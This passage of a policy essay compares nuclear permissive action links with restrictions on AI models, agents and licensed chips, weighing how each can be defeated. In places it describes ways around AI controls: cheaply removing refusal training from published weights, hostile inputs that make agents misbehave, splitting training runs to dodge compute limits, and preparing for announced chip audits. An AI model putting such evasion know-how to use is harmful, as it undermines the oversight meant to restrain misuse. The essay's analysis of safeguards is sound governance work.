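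| Published model weights | Everyone who downloads them | None | Under 20 cents for an ordinary refusal, much more for missing knowledge | Every downloader's |
| Chips with renewable licences (proposed) | The owner | A regulator or group of states | Unknown | The issuer's and the chipmaker's |

In every nuclear case where a lock restrains the custodian, someone else holds the code. Among the AI cases, this is clearly true only of the agent without access and the licensed chip, which nobody has built.

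Nuclear locks also restrain people below the President but never the President, whom Department of Defense policy makes "the sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. An AI restriction that bound a chief executive or a head of government would therefore have to do more than nuclear locks have ever done.

Seven conditions make a coded lock work well, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

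| Condition | Nuclear weapon with a later lock | Model weights | AI agent | Chip with a proposed lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The thing is useless without the code | Yes, as a weapon | Only while encrypted | For the blocked act | Nearly |
| 2. The code can be kept from the custodian | Until the order to fire | Not while he runs the model | For acts outside its work | Yes |
| 3. Defeat takes longer than the response | Usually | Only before the file gets out | Seldom | Doubtful against a state |
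| 4. A failed attempt ruins the thing | Reportedly | No | It may lose its access | In the strictest design |
| 5. Success opens only one copy | If the codes differ | No | Partly | If there is no shared weakness |
| 6. The mechanism can recognise the forbidden use | It doesn't need to | Poorly | It doesn't need to if access is withheld | Location and quantity, but not purpose |
| 7. Those who must install the lock accept it | After decades of resistance | Against thieves | Where access isn't useful | Not if they distrust the issuer |

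### Useless without the code

A thief who seizes a locked warhead on an airfield can't set it off, which is what matters for the first few hours. The warhead still has some value to him because it contains nuclear material.

Readable model weights have no such locked state. They run on any suitable machine, and training a model to refuse affects only some of its answers. An agent without the bank password can't make payments but can do all its other work, as its owner intends. The chip design that cuts performance to 1 percent comes closest to a locked warhead.

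Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only approved chips can use them. This is probably the most promising way to lock a model, but it would be only as secure as the chips, and it would not protect any model whose weights have already been published unencrypted.

Locking an AI model also denies the user less than locking a nuclear weapon does. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even the crudest one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with performance. A custodian locked out of the best model can use the second best, and Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the leaders were free to download. Those older models are good enough for many purposes, including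 harmful ones.

### Keeping the code from the custodian

The political scientist Vipin Narang describes nuclear locks as a way to delay the people who have the weapons until somebody removes the control, after which those people take over. Crews therefore go without the code only until they are ordered to fire. Governments can accept this because they almost never give that order. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a code that crews may never need can stay in a distant safe.

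People use AI all day. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine needs the weights in readable form for as long as it runs, and an agent needs its passwords while it works.

An agent's owner could issue permission for one act at a time, such as a code that lets the agent pay one invoice and then expires. But if the agent pays 500 invoices a day, somebody has to issue 500 codes, and will soon have a program do it automatically. The nuclear method therefore works best for things an AI system should do only occasionally, such as erasing a customer database or starting a very large training run.

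Chips suit this kind of lock because the issuer can keep the key used to create licences in its own building. The owner needs only a new licence every few weeks or months.

### Twelve hours of delay

Suppose a thief needs 12 hours to defeat a lock and soldiers can reach it in 6. If an alarm sounds when he starts work, the soldiers arrive with 6 hours to spare. If nobody notices him for 8 hours, he needs only 4 more, and the soldiers arrive 2 hours too late.

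The general rule in physical security, according to a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (2024), is that guards must be able to reach the target in less time than the delay that remains when they detect the intruder. "There is no delay without detection," one slide reads. An alarm counts as detection only once a person has looked at it and decided that it is real.

The same lock takes 12 hours to defeat, so a custodian who has a year could defeat it 730 times. A lock ten times stronger would take him five days. The lock helps against him only if somebody outside finds out what he is doing and can stop him, as Russia or the United States might have been able to do during the months Ukraine would have needed.

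People guarding model weights have to respond before a thief finishes copying them. An agent may require a response within seconds, so people usually need an automatic block or something like the Princeton throttle, which slows the agent until a person can look.

A chip's owner has years to tamper with it, so the response would have to be an inspection followed by sanctions or a refusal to sell the owner more chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, describes a weakness in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes come at short notice.

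Predictable audits would still catch an owner who had sold his chips to a smuggler and couldn't get them back, but they would be much less useful against an owner who kept the chips and was secretly trying to defeat the lock.

### Ruin after a failed attempt

A thief with one warhead can't learn by trial and error if a mistake leaves him with a weapon that only the factory can repair. But an owner of 10,000 chips can spare ten for practice, and someone attacking a weights file can open another copy after a failed attempt.

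Destroying what a lock protects may seem excessive when limiting attempts would be enough. A bank blocks a card after a few wrong PINs, and a customer who made an honest mistake gets a new one. Companies can similarly close the account of an agent that keeps requesting something forbidden. Where this works, it is better than destruction because a false alarm does much less harm.

But the limit works only if the attacker can't alter the count of failures. The bank keeps the count on its own computers. A weights file on the attacker's machine can't keep a reliable count, because a fresh copy has no record of earlier failures. An operator whose agent account has been closed may also be able to open another, so the limit is only as strict as the checks on new accounts.

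### A hundred locks and one file

A hypothetical depot holds 100 weapons, each with its own lock and code. A team that already knows how to defeat the lock needs 12 hours and $50,000 for each weapon. Opening all of them would take 1,200 hours, or 50 days of work around the clock, and cost $5 million.

If 100 people want the same restricted AI model, and its safeguard also takes 12 hours and $50,000 to remove, only one of them has to remove it. The other 99 can copy the result, so the average cost is $500 per person. With 10,000 users, it falls to $5.

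This comparison slightly overstates the protection that nuclear locks provide. An attacker must defeat a hundred locks separately only if their codes differ, and a universal Minuteman code would unlock the whole force at once. One weapon is also enough to destroy a city, even if 99 others stay locked. Separate locks therefore do more to stop a state that wants an arsenal than a terrorist who wants one bomb.

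A single defeated lock matters less for chips than for warheads, because anyone training a leading model needs thousands of unlocked chips, though a weakness shared across the chips would remove that advantage. A single defeat matters most for published weights, because once one person removes the restrictions, everybody can share the unlocked version.

Agents fall in between. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, and an input that makes one agent misbehave will probably work on the others. But each company has its own passwords, so each agent can damage only what it has access to. That is a good reason not to give one agent or account access to everything.

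### Recognising the forbidden use

A nuclear lock cannot distinguish a lawful launch from an unlawful one. It blocks both until it receives the code, so whoever sends the code must judge whether the launch is lawful. Blocking every launch by default is tolerable because nobody needs to detonate nuclear weapons routinely.

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear controls are easier partly because civilian and military programmes are distinct. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel, and the United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. It isn't quite as clear as they suggest, since a few countries use extracted plutonium in civilian reactors, but it is much clearer than any in AI. They write that a system that helps chemists make a medicine could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and that a program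 that drafts business emails could also draft disinformation.

A chip can measure its location and how much computation it does, but a regulator can't tell from those measurements what the computation is for. Even a limit on the amount of computation takes some judgment to enforce, because a large training run can be split into small jobs and somebody has to work out which ones belong together. Ansari compares the problem to money laundering, where criminals split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting threshold.

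One way round this difficulty is to copy the nuclear lock more exactly and block everything, so that no mechanism has to recognise misuse. An agent with no connection to a nuclear command system can't misuse it, however anyone defines misuse. The agent can't do anything useful there either. That loss is acceptable for a nuclear command system, but a chemistry assistant restricted in the same way would have to refuse to discuss chemistry.

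### Getting the lock installed

American officers resisted PALs, and the Navy held out for three decades, but they all worked for a government that could order them to comply and that kept the codes itself. In return for accepting them, the Air Force was also allowed to spread its weapons over more bases.

Nobody has that kind of authority over AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Developers readily accept controls against thieves, because theft hurts them too, but have been slower to accept controls on their own leadership. Companies that use agents often don't want to withhold access from them, because that access makes the agents useful.

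The politics of chips have already moved away from locks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill must not be read as requiring anything that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. The clause addresses Nvidia's complaint about kill switches, but it also means the bill doesn't require the only feature that would have made the restriction self-enforcing.

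Nvidia has since tightened its own rules, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported on 30 November. Certain overseas cloud providers will have to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The timing suggests that the company was responding to Congress at least as much as to smuggling. This rule is compliance-dependent, though Nvidia can refuse to sell the next generation of chips to a provider that breaks it.

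Buyers might accept locked chips in exchange for access, as the Air Force accepted locks in exchange for the freedom to disperse its weapons. If Washington allowed locked chips into countries that now get none, some buyers would surely prefer a chip with a foreign key to no chip. Smuggling weakens this offer, because a buyer who can get unlocked chips has less reason to accept locked ones. Gomes notes that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months, so the offer would work only alongside much better enforcement.

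### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Published comparisons of AI with nuclear technology mostly concern treaties and agencies, and only occasionally mention locks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress that the agency is a poor model for AI.

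The critics' main argument is that AI has no ingredient as easy to keep scarce as nuclear material. AI Frontiers calls the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons essentially an export cartel, which works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers already move them, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. This is a strong argument against relying on chip controls for decades, but it has little bearing on whether a company can keep a password from its AI agent.

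The critics mostly recommend compliance-dependent restrictions instead. AI Frontiers recommends standards organizations like those for aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules about manoeuvring near each other's ships without giving up any ships. Klyman and Piliero argue that a rule about behaviour lasts longer than a rule about technology because it doesn't become obsolete when the technology changes.

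That point is fair and may be the best reason not to aim for self-enforcement in every case. But the two navies could see each other, met repeatedly, and both wanted to avoid collisions, none of which is true of someone who has downloaded a model and intends to commit a crime with it.

Supporters of the analogy sometimes cite monitoring systems rather than locks. In an article posted by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, its researcher Tim Fist cites the network of seismometers that detects underground nuclear tests and so makes treaties limiting them possible. Because seismometers detect tests but don't stop them, this precedent supports location reports and inspections better than it supports chips that shut themselves off.

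Hatz defends the comparison on broader grounds. She argues that nuclear history gives people precise terms for thinking about AI, makes ambitious proposals respectable, and is useful even where it doesn't fit, because people learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a persuasive case for studying the analogy, but it gives no reason to expect that a given nuclear mechanism will work for AI. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work she reviews, concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

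Matheny's idea of a lock that competitors would want to use also needs qualifying, because a rival might want a PAL to protect its own weapons from a thief or a disloyal unit. Klyman and Piliero write that the Americans shared PALs with the Soviet Union, whereas Thomas Reed, the former Air Force secretary, said the Soviets showed no interest in the offer. Either way, the Soviets would have kept their own codes.

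The closest AI equivalents are better ways for developers to protect their own weights and limit their own agents. A chip that needs a licence from a foreign government is more like a PAL on Soviet missiles with the codes held in Washington. Even helping another country protect its own systems may be difficult. Hatz describes a study in which Jeffrey Ding found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology took a great deal of trust, since each side risked revealing its secrets.

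The nuclear record is also weaker evidence that locks work than it looks. As far as the public knows, nobody has launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, but that is as true of Britain's submarines, which lack coded locks, as it is of missiles that have them. The record therefore doesn't show whether the locks have prevented a disaster.

### A difference of kind or degree

Almost any lock can be defeated with enough time and money, so one could compare restrictions by how much they cost to break. If punishment also counts as a cost, a $1 million fine and a lock that costs $1 million to defeat should deter the same people.

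A $1 million fine deters less than a lock that costs $1 million to defeat, because the fine applies only to people who get caught. If one violator in ten is caught, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $100,000, while everyone who defeats the lock has to spend the full $1 million first. The fine also does little to stop a person who doesn't care about the future, and it is hard to see how it would deter an AI agent.

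A custodian can change his mind in a minute without anyone else knowing, whereas defeating a lock takes work that other people may notice before it succeeds. Even a weak lock therefore has some value, provided somebody is watching.

A custodian who needs nothing further differs in kind from one who still needs something, but how much he needs is a matter of degree, and in practice that often matters more. A refusal that someone can remove for 20 cents is self-enforcing in the strict sense, since he does have to remove it, but it would be foolish to treat it differently from a no-entry sign. Sandia's rule, under which a lock counts if it holds until help arrives, is a reasonable place to draw the line.

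Some hardware restrictions also depend on compliance. The tamper-evident chips that Ansari would accept against states only make tampering more likely to be discovered, so the restriction holds only if the state fears the consequences.

### Somebody's earlier compliance

Every coded lock in these cases depends on people to fit it, set a proper code and keep the code secret. The Strategic Air Command apparently failed to set a proper code. A chip lock would depend on everyone who designed and made the chip. If every lock ultimately depends on someone's obedience, there might seem to be no distinction between self-enforcing and compliance-dependent restrictions.

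The main purpose of a nuclear lock is to change whose obedience a government needs and when. Without a lock, the government relies on every crew on every shift, including shifts when the crew may think a war has begun. A lock lets it rely instead on a smaller group who set and keep the codes. The people who install the lock can work in peacetime, with inspectors to check them, while a crew under attack has minutes to decide and nobody to check its decision.

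Some of this compliance has to continue for as long as the lock is in use. A code holder has to keep the code secret, and an issuer of chip licences has to keep deciding whether to renew them. Other restrictions need compliance only once. After a developer has trained a model without texts on biological threats, nobody can give that model the missing knowledge just by threatening the company or bribing an employee. Restoring it would take further training, though the developer could still use the texts to train its next model.

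A few barriers don't depend on anyone's compliance. Ukraine's SS-24 missiles could not hit Moscow because it was too close, though nobody had intended that as a safeguard. In AI, the price of computing used to stop most people from running a capable model, though no rule forbade it. That barrier has largely gone for models as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model at that level fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.
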